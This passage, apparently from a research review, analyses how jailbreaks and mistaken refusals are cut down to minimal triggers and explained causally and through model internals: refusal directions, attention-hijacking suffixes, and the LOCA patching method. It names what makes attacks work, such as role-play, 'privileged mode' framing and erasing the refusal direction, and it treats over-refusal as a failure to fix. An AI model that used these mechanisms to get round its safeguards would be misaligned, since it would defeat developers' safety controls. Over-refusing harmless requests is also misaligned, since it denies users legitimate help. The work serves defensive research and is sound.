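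The studies also stopped cutting at different points. DDOR continues until no single component can be removed. Mu and colleagues removed only the tokens that their method rated as unimportant, and a reducer that tried every deletion might have removed more. But they also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. That test accepts many harmless replies, so a stricter judge might have rejected some of the shortened suffixes. The two errors work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

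## From a minimal prompt to the cause of the failure

Suppose a reducer cuts a jailbreak down to three components, and one of them, $c$, tells the model to play a role. A developer who reads the result may conclude that role-play caused the failure. That could mean three different things:

- The three components $S$ are enough for the failure. Together with the request, they reach the required success rate, so $h(S) \ge \tau$.
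- The prompt needs the role-play instruction. Without it the rate drops below the threshold, so $h(S \setminus \{c\}) < \tau$.
- Role-play instructions make harmful answers more likely across many prompts.

The last claim is about an average. Let $h_j$ be the success rate for the $j$-th of $N$ combinations of request, surrounding text $S_j$ and model. The average effect of adding $c$ is

$$
\bar{\Delta}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[h_j(S_j \cup \{c\}) - h_j(S_j)\big].
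$$

A 1-minimal trigger supports the first two claims but provides little evidence about the third, because it comes from a single combination. For example, an instruction that adds 55 percentage points in one prompt and subtracts 7 in each of nine others has an average effect of −0.8 points. The second claim also holds only for the reduced prompt, since the original may have worked just as well without the instruction.

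### How reduction hides a cause

Suppose a prompt contains six components around a fixed request, and the model gives a harmful answer exactly when component 1 is present with component 2 or component 5. ddmin first tests components 1 to 3, gets a harmful answer and discards the rest. It ends with components 1 and 2, which together still produce a harmful answer, and removing either one from this reduced prompt stops it. But removing only component 2 from the original prompt doesn't stop the harmful answer, because component 5 is still there. A developer who trains the model to resist component 2 may therefore leave the original jailbreak working, and the reduced prompt doesn't show that component 5 can replace component 2.

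Attempts to define causation run into the same puzzle. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revises a definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001. The definition covers actual causation, which concerns particular events, such as what gave one man cancer. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim and closer to an average effect. Lawyers use the but-for test for particular events, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match there, and either alone would have been enough to burn it. The forest would have burned without the lightning and also without the match, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

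Halpern's revised definition has three conditions:

1. The suspected cause and the effect both happened.
2. Some change to the suspected cause would have prevented the effect, possibly with certain other facts held as they actually were.
3. The suspected cause is minimal, meaning that no part of it meets the first two conditions by itself.

Without the third condition, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping a cigarette and sneezing. This looks like 1-minimality, but it applies to a different set. A reducer searches for a small set of components whose presence is enough for the failure. Halpern's definition picks out a minimal set whose *change* would have prevented it. For the six components, the answers differ:

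| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| ddmin | Components 1 and 2 |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | Component 1 is one cause, and components 2 and 5 together are another |
| The 2001 and 2005 definitions | Components 1, 2 and 5 are each a cause |

The older definitions count component 2 separately because they also allow hypothetical changes to other facts, such as removing component 5 to test whether component 2 would then matter.

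A reducer can find the causes in the middle row if it works on a list of deletions. It starts by deleting all six components, which makes the model refuse, then searches for fewer deletions that still make it refuse. On this example, ddmin returns the deletion of component 1. If the tester protects component 1 and runs ddmin again, it returns the deletion of components 2 and 5. That result is more useful for a repair, because a monotonic failure ends only when at least one component of *every* minimal trigger is gone.

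Halpern and Pearl also described a stricter notion, strong causation, which they thought too demanding. It requires the cause to produce the effect whatever values the other variables in a chosen set take. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) argues that the notion deserves more attention because it captures one sense in which a cause is sufficient. A strong cause in a prompt would be a trigger that works whatever text surrounds it. If a failure is monotonic, a minimal trigger works with any selection of the prompt's other original components, but it may not work with new text. Qwen3-30B answered 70% of the new prompts that contained one of DDOR's refusal triggers, so those triggers usually didn't cause a refusal in new text.

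Some questions about causes can't be answered by editing text alone. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Most people would say Suzy broke the bottle, but a table of who threw and whether the bottle broke is identical to the one for the forest fire. Halpern separates the cases by adding variables for whose rock hit. For a jailbreak, those variables would be inside the model, so determining whether component 2 or component 5 caused the failure in the original prompt would require intervening on the model's activations.

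### Fragments that mean nothing to people

An older objection to reduction is also that the text it leaves may explain nothing. In 2018, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* deleted unimportant words from inputs while keeping the model's answer the same, then tested people on the shortened inputs. Human accuracy fell from 81 to 32 on a 100-point scale for reading-comprehension questions, and from 76% to 41% for questions about images. When people compared these inputs with versions randomly cut to the same length, their preferences were split almost evenly.

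One question asked where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying passage named a practice site for each team. The first word removed from the question was "Broncos". No person could then have known which team the question meant, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* attributes this to overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. Training models to be uncertain about the shortened inputs barely changed their accuracy on normal ones. It increased the average length of the reduced reading-comprehension questions from 2.3 words to 5.0, which is still short. Reduced inputs in the other two tasks grew by less than a word on average.

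Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) quantified the objection in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*. They ran delta debugging on programs that neural networks had correctly flagged as containing a security bug. Each shortened program had to compile, and the network had to keep flagging it. Then they checked whether the original bug was still there. In one case, the bug was a line that copied text into a space one character too small, and the network still flagged the reduced program after that line had been removed.

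One study of neural bug detectors compared recall, the share of buggy programs that a network flags, with a stricter version that counts a flagged program only if its reduced form still contains the bug.

| Test programs | Recall | Recall if the reduced program must contain the bug |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (artificial) | 95–100% | 58–63% |
| Juliet (artificial) | 99–100% | 76–77% |
| Functions from GitHub projects | 55–70% | 46–61% |

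Each range covers three kinds of network. On the artificial programs, minimization kept the bug in almost the same cases for all three, although their designs differ greatly. Suneja and colleagues take this as a sign that all three had learned quirks of the datasets. Even the stricter figures may overstate the networks' performance, because a still smaller program without the bug might also have been flagged.

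These networks were small and specialized, so the results are weak evidence about current language models. The reply to the objection still holds, though. A fragment that a person finds meaningless can reveal what the model relies on, and a developer needs to know that in order to change it. In *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021), the same team applied this idea by shortening training programs, labeling each according to whether it still contained its bug, and adding them to the training data. This raised the share of bugs that networks flagged for the right reason by a factor of up to 4.8. Showing the networks simple programs before complex ones helped much less, raising the share by up to 32%.

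The reply is incomplete, though, because a fragment shows only what is enough to produce the model's output, and the model may have handled the full input differently. This doubt doesn't apply to the "Broncos" case, because that word was deleted first. The rest of the question was intact, so the model really was ignoring the word in a question close to the original. Later deletions are weaker evidence because the remaining text is unlike anything the user wrote.

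The objection is also weaker against jailbreak reductions than against reductions of refusals. The networks in these experiments had to pick an answer for any input, while a chat model can ask what the user means. In a jailbreak reduction, the request stays whole and the judge checks that the reply answers it. A harmful answer to a clear harmful request is therefore still a failure, even if the leftover words around the request are odd. Refusing a fragment such as "kill children?" is excusable because the fragment doesn't make clear what the user wants.

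### Tests on the full prompt and on new ones

A tester can close much of this gap with three further experiments.

**Restoring the component elsewhere.** The tester deletes a component from the reduced prompt, confirms that the model refuses, and puts the component back in a different place. If the harmful answers return, the component's content matters more than its position. The tester can also add the component to another shortened version of the prompt that the model refuses. If that restores the failure, the component probably does more than complete one particular fragment.

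**Replacing only the trigger.** The tester takes the full original prompt and replaces only the trigger with neutral text. If the model now refuses, at least part of the trigger was necessary for the original failure. This experiment would expose component 5 in the example above, because the model would still answer with component 2 replaced. The experiment needs two controls. One is an equally large edit outside the trigger, in case any change would have stopped the failure. The other is a fresh set of replies to the unedited prompt, in case the failure comes and goes by chance.

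**Testing the trigger elsewhere.** To estimate a trigger's average effect, the tester has to try the same components with other requests and on other models, and compare each result with the result of the request alone. Ten replies to each of 20 requests are more informative than 200 replies to one, because anything peculiar to that one request would affect all 200. A trigger that works only with its original request may depend on a link between them, such as a story that makes that question seem natural.

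### What DDOR's repairs show

In Zhou and colleagues' repairs, GPT-4o replaced only the trigger with milder words, which is a version of the second experiment on refusals. The repairs ended an average of 52% of refusals on OR-Bench and 86% on XSTest, but results varied considerably between models.

| Model | OR-Bench, trigger rewritten | OR-Bench, whole prompt rewritten | XSTest, trigger rewritten | XSTest, whole prompt rewritten |
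|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 50% | 72% | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62% | 72% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 56% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 59% | 87% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 57% | 73% | 83% | 96% |

The reduction had already shown that each trigger was enough to cause a refusal. The repair tests whether the trigger was also necessary for the full prompt to be refused, and in almost half the OR-Bench cases it did not clearly show that it was. Either another part of the prompt was also enough, as with components 2 and 5, or the new wording still sounded risky. Running the reducer again on each rewritten prompt would help distinguish these explanations, because it would return either a different phrase or the rewritten one.

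The XSTest figures are less reliable than they look because they seem to come from very few prompts. For example, 92.31% is 12 out of 13, and 83.33% could be 15 out of 18. If the smallest matching fractions are the right ones, the six models refused about 122 prompts in total, and rewriting only the trigger fixed four more of them than rewriting the whole prompt.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with rewriting the whole prompt and with fine-tuning the model. To support a causal claim, they also needed a control that made equally large edits outside the trigger. If such edits ended 10% of the OR-Bench refusals, the trigger would account for about 42 of the 52 percentage points, but if they ended 40%, it would account for only about 12. Adding this control would have taken little extra work.

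Some of the OR-Bench repairs may have led models to answer unsafe prompts. To test their safety filter, Zhou and colleagues had experts label 150 prompts from this benchmark and 150 from a companion set of harmful ones. The experts judged only 102 of the 300 safe, so at least 48 of the 150 supposedly harmless prompts were unsafe. If a model refuses one of those but answers a version with milder words and the same meaning, the edit has worked more like a jailbreak than a repair.

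In the Aider coding assistant, rewriting the trigger ended 121 of 191 refusals (63%), which helps the user without changing the model. The fine-tuning method does change the model, and it ended 17%, 7% and 61% of the OR-Bench refusals on the three open models where Zhou and colleagues could run it.

### A causal graph from 35,000 attempts

*A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* starts instead with average effects across its jailbreak attempts, each described by 37 features. A program computed some features, such as the length of the template, and GPT-4o judged others, such as whether the prompt has a commanding tone. A neural network then learned a causal graph, in which an arrow from one feature to another, or to a type of reply, represents a direct influence.

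The main direct causes of harmful answers in the graph were the type of encryption, a character with idealized positive traits, an implied background situation, the number of steps in the task, and the amount of background information. A reducer that works on sentences could not have identified the number of steps as a cause, because no single sentence contains it.

However, the list is hard to use to fix a model. The same five features are the main direct causes of replies that contain a warning, and four of them are also among the main direct causes of refusals. The list also omits the size and direction of each effect, so a developer learns that a positive character influences the reply, but not whether removing the character would make the model safer.

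The graph also depends on strong assumptions. It may not contain loops, so no feature can influence another that influences it in turn. The researchers' prior knowledge ruled out about two thirds of the possible arrows in advance, leaving 628 of 1,764. Within those limits, the choice of algorithm made a large difference:

| Algorithm | Arrows in the graph |
|---|---|
| PC, a standard method based on statistical independence | 174 |
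| The study's own method | 213 |
| DirectLiNGAM, another standard method | 381 |

A moderate number of arrows in a causal graph is not evidence that they are the right ones, though *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* presents its graph as a good balance between too sparse and too dense.

As a check, the researchers shuffled the data so that features no longer matched replies, then learned the graph again. It shrank from 213 arrows to 78, which is good evidence that the original graph reflects real patterns in the data. But this check can't separate causes from correlations, because shuffling destroys both. Suppose people who write idealized characters into their prompts also tend to add a lot of background, and only the background affects the model. The character would still be correlated with harmful answers, and shuffling would remove that correlation too.

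The sample is also effectively smaller than 35,000, because most of the features describe the template and there were only 100 templates. That makes it difficult to estimate the effects of 37 features, especially if several usually occur together. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking may have changed since.

Experiments that add or remove a feature at random avoid the problem of correlated features, because the tester controls which prompts contain the feature. The graph could provide a shortlist of features to test, and reduction could provide another, made up of components that were enough to cause the failure in at least one real prompt. A feature on both lists would be sensible to test first.

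### How many weaknesses lie behind many jailbreaks

A developer with 500 working jailbreaks would like to know how many distinct weaknesses they exploit. Compiler engineers face the same problem with fuzzers, programs that generate random test cases in bulk. In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, Chen, Groce and colleagues (2013) collected 3,799 C programs that made one version of the GCC compiler crash or produce wrong code. These failures came from only 46 bugs, and the fuzzers hit some bugs thousands of times more often than others.

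C-Reduce did part of the sorting by reducing many different programs to exactly the same text. The 2,501 programs that crashed the compiler became 704 distinct ones, but the 1,298 that it compiled into wrong code only fell to 1,275. That left 1,979 distinct programs for 46 bugs, or about 43 per bug. Counting distinct minimal triggers would probably overstate the number of weaknesses in a language model too, since prose offers even more ways to express the same thing.

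Chen and colleagues therefore measured how different the reduced programs were from each other. Some of their measures compared the text, for example by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one program into another. Others compared which functions of the compiler ran. They then ordered the programs for variety, always adding the one furthest from its nearest neighbor among those already listed. A developer who reads from the top sees very different failures first and near-duplicates last. Reading in this order found the distinct crash bugs 32 times faster than reading in random order, and the distinct wrong-code bugs 2.6 times faster. Starting the list with examples of known bugs pushes similar cases to the end, which would help a safety team that keeps receiving variations on one jailbreak.

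For jailbreaks, the difficulty is choosing a measure of distance. Zhou and colleagues found 15 clusters of refusal triggers, but their method allowed only 5 to 20, so it could not have reported three weaknesses or 100. The clusters also group triggers by subject, but triggers about different subjects may exploit the same weakness, and the text surrounding a jailbreak's request often has no subject in common with it. It may be more informative to compare triggers by which models they work on, which requests they work with, and which replacements disable them.

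Compiler researchers can check how they grouped failures by seeing which ones each repair fixes. Chen and colleagues set out to build a patched compiler for each bug for this purpose. A model developer could likewise train against one group of jailbreaks and see which others stop working. The evidence would be weaker, because safety training changes behavior broadly and may stop several unrelated jailbreaks at once. But if a jailbreak still works after training that stops the rest of its group, it probably belongs in a different group.

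*On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can skip reduction. It searches a compiler's history for the change that first made each program fail, then groups programs that share that change. Because one change can introduce several bugs, the method also compares which compiler optimizations each failure needs. Finding the same number of distinct bugs took developers 34% less work than with the best method of Chen's type and 11% less than with a newer method. The bisection method worked about as well on unreduced programs, and skipping reduction saves hours per program and avoids slippage.

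A laboratory that saves copies of a model during training could try the same thing by finding the earliest copy that each jailbreak works on. Jailbreaks that start working at the same point may have a common origin. But a success rate can rise gradually or go up and down, so the tester would need to set a threshold and take many samples from each copy. Training also adjusts the whole model at once, whereas a compiler change is usually a few readable lines.

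### Publishing a minimal trigger

A minimal trigger is useful to attackers for the same reasons it is useful to developers. It is short, easy to adapt, and free of text that a filter might detect. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) points out that attackers can also use groups of failures to pick out the few vulnerabilities most likely to give them reliable access. The follow-up experiments add to the risk because a table of the requests and models on which a trigger works also shows attackers how to use it.

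Most of the scientific value doesn't depend on the prompt's exact words. A researcher can publish the number and type of components, the success rate with and without each one, the threshold, the judge's error rates and the models tested. A reader can assess the finding from a statement like "Removing component 3, a role-play instruction of 12 words, cut the rate from 40% to 2%." The developers of affected models need the full text, preferably before anything is published. Other researchers could request it to repeat the work.

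Delaying publication until a repair is made helps only if the repair covers more than the published trigger. In the six-component example, a developer who fixes component 2 and then allows publication has left component 5 working, and attackers can learn from the published text what kind of substitute to look for. Before allowing publication, the developer should therefore retest the original prompt and run the reducer on whatever still works. Publishing triggers of mistaken refusals carries less risk, and Zhou and colleagues printed 30 of theirs. Even so, an attacker can use a long list of these triggers to learn which words to avoid.

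## What minimal explanations show inside the model

A reducer works only with prompts and replies, so it can show that a jailbreak needs a certain sentence but not what that sentence does to the model. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, change some of them, and check whether the reply changes. They can then minimize these internal changes instead of the text, looking for the fewest that make a successful jailbreak fail.

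### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn adds something to this vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The intermediate vectors are called activations. The model computes the probabilities for the first token of its reply from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In a chat model, that last token belongs to a template that the chat software wraps around the user's message. The template ends with a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

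Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. If $v$ is a unit vector along such a direction, then $v^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$. To find a concept's direction, researchers often take the average activation for prompts that involve the concept and subtract the average for prompts that don't.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts to look for. It is a small network that learns to approximate each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list:

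$$
f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.
$$

The vector $f$ gives the strength of each direction and is mostly zeros, and $W_d$ contains the directions. People label each direction by reading the texts in which it is strongest, so the labels are interpretations and can be wrong.

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the reply. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on another prompt and overwrites some activations with the saved ones. A patch can also replace a single concept. If $h_j$ comes from a jailbreak and $h_o$ from the original request, which the model refused, the patched activation is

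$$
\tilde{h} = h_j - v v^\top h_j + v v^\top h_o.
$$

This replaces the jailbreak's amount of the concept $v$ with the amount from the refused request and leaves everything else unchanged.

### Searching for the fewest changes

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, from May 2026, uses such patches in a method named LOCA. It starts with a plain harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered, then goes through these steps:

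1. **Match the tokens.** The jailbreak is usually much longer than the request, so LOCA repeats the request's tokens until the two messages have the same length, or skips some if the request is longer. Each token of the jailbreak then has a partner. The template tokens are the same in both prompts and need no adjustment.
2. **Score every possible change.** A change replaces one concept at one token with its partner's value. The score estimates how much closer this would bring the first token of the reply to the refusal.
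3. **Make the change with the best score.**
4. **Score everything again** with that change in place, and repeat.

Let $p_o$ and $p_j$ be the probabilities for the first reply token after the original request and after the jailbreak. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)$, which is zero when the two are identical. For token $i$ with partner $m(i)$, the score is

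$$
d(i, v) = \Big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^\top v\Big]\,\Big[(h_{o,m(i)} - h_{j,i})^\top v\Big].
$$

The first bracket is the rate at which the gap changes as the activation moves along $v$, and the second is the distance the patch would move the activation. If the rate is $-0.5$ and the distance is 2, the patch should narrow the gap by about 1. LOCA picks the patch with the lowest score. It estimates the effects because a long prompt and a large autoencoder allow tens of millions of possible patches, far too many to try. On Llama 3.1 8B, the estimates correlated at 0.81 with the real effects of 28,000 patches, and the errors were largest in the earliest layers.

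The experiments made 20 changes to each jailbreak and recorded when the most likely first token became the one that began the original refusal.

LOCA builds a set of changes by adding to it, whereas ddmin starts with a set and removes from it. LOCA never checks whether a later change has made an earlier one unnecessary, so its result is small but not necessarily 1-minimal. Running ddmin on the finished list would fix this with few tests.

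### How many changes it took

The LOCA study took its pairs of prompts from a held-out fifth of the 10,800 jailbreak attempts collected in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024). That paper applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests.

| Model | Suitable pairs | Where refusal generally returned | Average changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | Early layers | 6–8 |
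| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 222 | By layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438, of which 140 tested | From layer 36 | 9 |

Two earlier methods mostly failed to restore the refusal even after 20 changes. Their developers designed them to find concepts that influence refusal in general, and the LOCA study had to adapt them to explain single jailbreaks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they work for their original purpose.

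An ablation on Gemma 2 helps to explain the difference. One version of LOCA averaged the rate in the first bracket over all tokens, and another scored each token separately but only once, at the start. The full method beat both on every measure. Rescoring matters because one change can make another redundant or newly effective, which is also why a reducer has to retest a component after deleting others. LOCA still took only seven seconds to choose 20 changes, compared with less than two for the earlier methods.

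In layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's message. In layer 7 it showed no strong tendency toward either the message or the template tokens, and by layer 15 it changed template tokens more often. The study also reports a shift from words to punctuation, but it counts every template token as punctuation, so this is partly the same finding. By the middle layers, much of the information that decides between refusing and answering is at tokens the user didn't write, so an explanation at that depth can identify a concept but often can't trace it to a particular sentence.

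### One jailbreak explained at two depths

In the study's worked example of a jailbreak, Llama was told it was operating in a privileged mode and asked how to buy firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal. The first, at a template token, strengthened a concept that is usually active after harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark in the message, weakened a concept associated with requests for computer code. The study concludes that the jailbreak had suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

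In layer 3, restoring the refusal for the same jailbreak took five changes, and the changed tokens included both of those from layer 11. The concepts were much harder to interpret. One was active in generic text, another in text about newsletters and website cookies, and a third at full stops in descriptions of chemical companies. The last change *strengthened* a concept associated with harmless questions, yet it produced the refusal. The study suggests that this label is probably wrong. The five changes do restore the refusal, but the explanation of why they work depends on the accuracy of the labels.

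LOCA's biggest limitation is that it measures refusal by the reply's first token. Many refusals begin with "I", but so do some harmful answers, including replies that open by declining and then comply. The refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word in 10% of suitable pairs on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma 2. For those pairs, the measured gap is almost zero from the start, so LOCA can report success at once without changing the outcome. When the study generated full replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks after all 20 changes and had a judge label them, LOCA still prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods. However, this doesn't show that six changes were enough to prevent a harmful answer later in the reply.

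Matching tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order. The study's tentative explanation is that most tokens of a harmful request carry similar safety information, so almost any can supply the patch. If so, where LOCA makes a change may be informative, but which token it copies from is not.

### One shared refusal signal

LOCA explains jailbreaks one at a time because researchers disagree about whether all jailbreaks work the same way. Much of the later work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones in 13 open chat models. Erasing the resulting direction made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. On this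 account, a jailbreak is any text that weakens the model's activation along this direction. They tested the idea with one machine-generated suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced the activation to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found signs that many kinds of jailbreak share a mechanism. For each kind, they computed the average difference between the model's activations with and without the jailbreak text. Subtracting the difference for one kind also stopped most jailbreaks of other kinds. The average success rate fell from 100% to under 14% for every kind on all four models, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector. But they found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak weakened the model's harm signal and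 how often it worked.

Later work has complicated those 2024 results. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous, ambiguous and impossible requests. The typical cosine similarity between two directions was only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect: the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. With the direction for safety refusals erased, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of ambiguous, incomplete or impossible requests. *Minionese* (2026) describes a related result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found infinite families of directions that can each control refusal.

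If many directions can trigger a refusal, subtracting a jailbreak's vector may push the model toward refusing regardless of how the jailbreak worked. Transfer between kinds of jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it seemed in 2024.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two places in the prompt in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At the last token of the user's message, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last token of the chat template, which follows the message, they clustered by whether the model refused. Jailbreaks generally produced a weak refusal signal at the template token, but some still produced a strong harmfulness signal at the end of the message.

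To separate the two signals, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harm direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter on the blog version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* questioned whether saying "No" here counts as refusing. A direction that only makes words like "No" more likely would give the same result whatever the model's assessment of harm, and Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a separate harm direction, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged.

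### Different routes for different attacks

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three types of successful jailbreak. The table shows the results from layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, measured before the model began its reply.

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | strong | weak |
| Rewrites the request | weak | strong |
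| Hides the request in computer code | weak | weak |

Rewritten requests got harmful answers even though the refusal signal was strong, which is evidence against the idea that this signal alone decides the outcome. During the first 32 tokens of the reply, when the model had already started to answer, both signals were also strong for personas and rewritten requests, and moderate for requests in code.

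Chua and colleagues then trained models to make the two signals rise together in both the prompt and the reply. Average attack success fell by a factor of about 4.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so linking the signals may account for only part of the improvement.

Kirch and colleagues similarly infer from 10,800 jailbreak attempts that different attack methods exploit different features. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak will succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on methods they had seen in training, and over 80% on three of the five models. On methods left out of training, their average accuracy was typically under 70%, and many did worse than guessing. But a probe can also score well on familiar methods by identifying the method, because some succeed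 far more often than others (on Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best 40%). Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method even if all the methods worked the same way internally.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* that jailbreaks reroute a model's computation along many paths and don't depend on a few features. They report that removing the three highest-ranked features stopped none of the successful attacks. But only four attacks had succeeded, all on Llama 2 7B, and LOCA typically needed more than three changes too. They also compared each attack with a harmless prompt, often on an unrelated subject, so some of the rerouting may come from the change of subject.

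### Suffixes and attention

Attention is the part of each layer that brings information from earlier tokens into later ones. With the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, the parts of the model that normally contribute most to the refusal signal took less information from the request and more from the suffix.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. When they blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful jailbreaks into failed ones with the same request, and most then succeeded. The suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the last template token as ordinary text or handwritten jailbreak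 instructions in the same position. Suffixes that contributed more tended to work on more requests (correlation 0.55).

Ben-Tov and colleagues used this finding to build a defense that reduces the strongest 1% of the message's contributions to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. The defense cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models and lowered scores on two general benchmarks by at most about 2 percentage points.

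How attack text works inside the model seems to depend on where it appears in the prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) tested a Llama model with machine-generated attack tokens placed before the request. The jailbreaks still worked, but in most layers attention stayed mainly on the request. Only the earlier layers gave more weight to the attack tokens. A tester who moves a component to see whether its position matters may therefore also change how it works.

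Explanations based on attention describe how a suffix acts on the model, and those based on the refusal signal describe what it changes, so the two are compatible. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that a suffix carries over to other prompts and models more often if it pushes activations further away from the refusal direction. The size of its shifts in other directions also mattered, so a weaker refusal signal is only part of the effect. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examined some of these other shifts, using labeled concepts instead of a single direction. Before the model wrote its first token, suffixes strengthened concepts such as producing harmful content and revealing secrets.

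### What a minimized prompt should contain

None of these studies reduced its jailbreaks to a minimal trigger, but their accounts imply different things about what a reducer would leave.

| Account | What should remain next to the request | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks weaken one shared refusal signal | Just enough text to weaken the signal, on any subject | Text that weakens the signal equally can't replace it |
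| Harm and refusal are separate signals | Text that makes the request seem harmless, text that discourages refusing, or both | Every necessary component weakens both signals together |
| Different attacks use different routes | Different kinds of text for different attacks | Components from one attack can replace those of another |
| Suffixes dominate attention | Most of the suffix, close to the end of the prompt | A few tokens work as well as the whole suffix |

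Mu and colleagues could remove only a small share of the suffix tokens. This fits the last row, but optimized suffixes should contain little padding whichever explanation is correct.

The accounts also imply different repairs. If there is one shared signal, training a model to keep it strong should stop many jailbreaks at once, including some that nobody has reduced. If jailbreaks work by different routes, a developer needs minimal triggers from each type of attack. Requests hidden in code are difficult for all four accounts, because the reducer may remove very little of the prompt.

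### Recording the signals during a reduction

No study published by December 2026 appears to have tracked these signals while reducing a jailbreak. The experiment needs only an open model and existing tools. The tester would hold the request fixed, run an ordinary reduction, and record for every candidate the harm signal at the end of the message, the refusal signal at the template tokens, and how much each component contributes through attention.

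These measurements add little compute to a reduction, because the model only has to process the prompt. They also involve no random sampling, so one measurement per candidate is enough. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, compared multiple-choice with open-ended questions by computing the cosine similarity between each prompt's activation and the refusal direction. It used the activation at the last token for Qwen 3 8B but at the fifth token from the end for Llama 3.1 8B, so the tester has to choose the position separately for each model.

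Suppose deleting component 2 cuts the success rate from 60% to 5%, raises the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal unchanged. Component 2 seems to work by weakening the refusal signal, but so far this is only a correlation. To test whether the signal causes the change, the tester leaves component 2 in the prompt and uses a patch to raise the refusal signal to the level it reached after the deletion. If the model now refuses about as often as it did without component 2, the signal can account for the component's effect. If the model keeps giving harmful answers, component 2 must also do something else. Repeating the patch with a random direction would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same result.

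The tester can then run LOCA on the same prompt and check whether the tokens LOCA changes belong to the components that the reducer kept. The comparison has to allow for chance, because if those components make up a fifth of the message, about a fifth of the changes would fall there anyway. The comparison also has to use early layers, because later changes tend to fall on template tokens, which belong to no component. But early layers are where LOCA's estimates are least accurate and its concepts are hardest to interpret.

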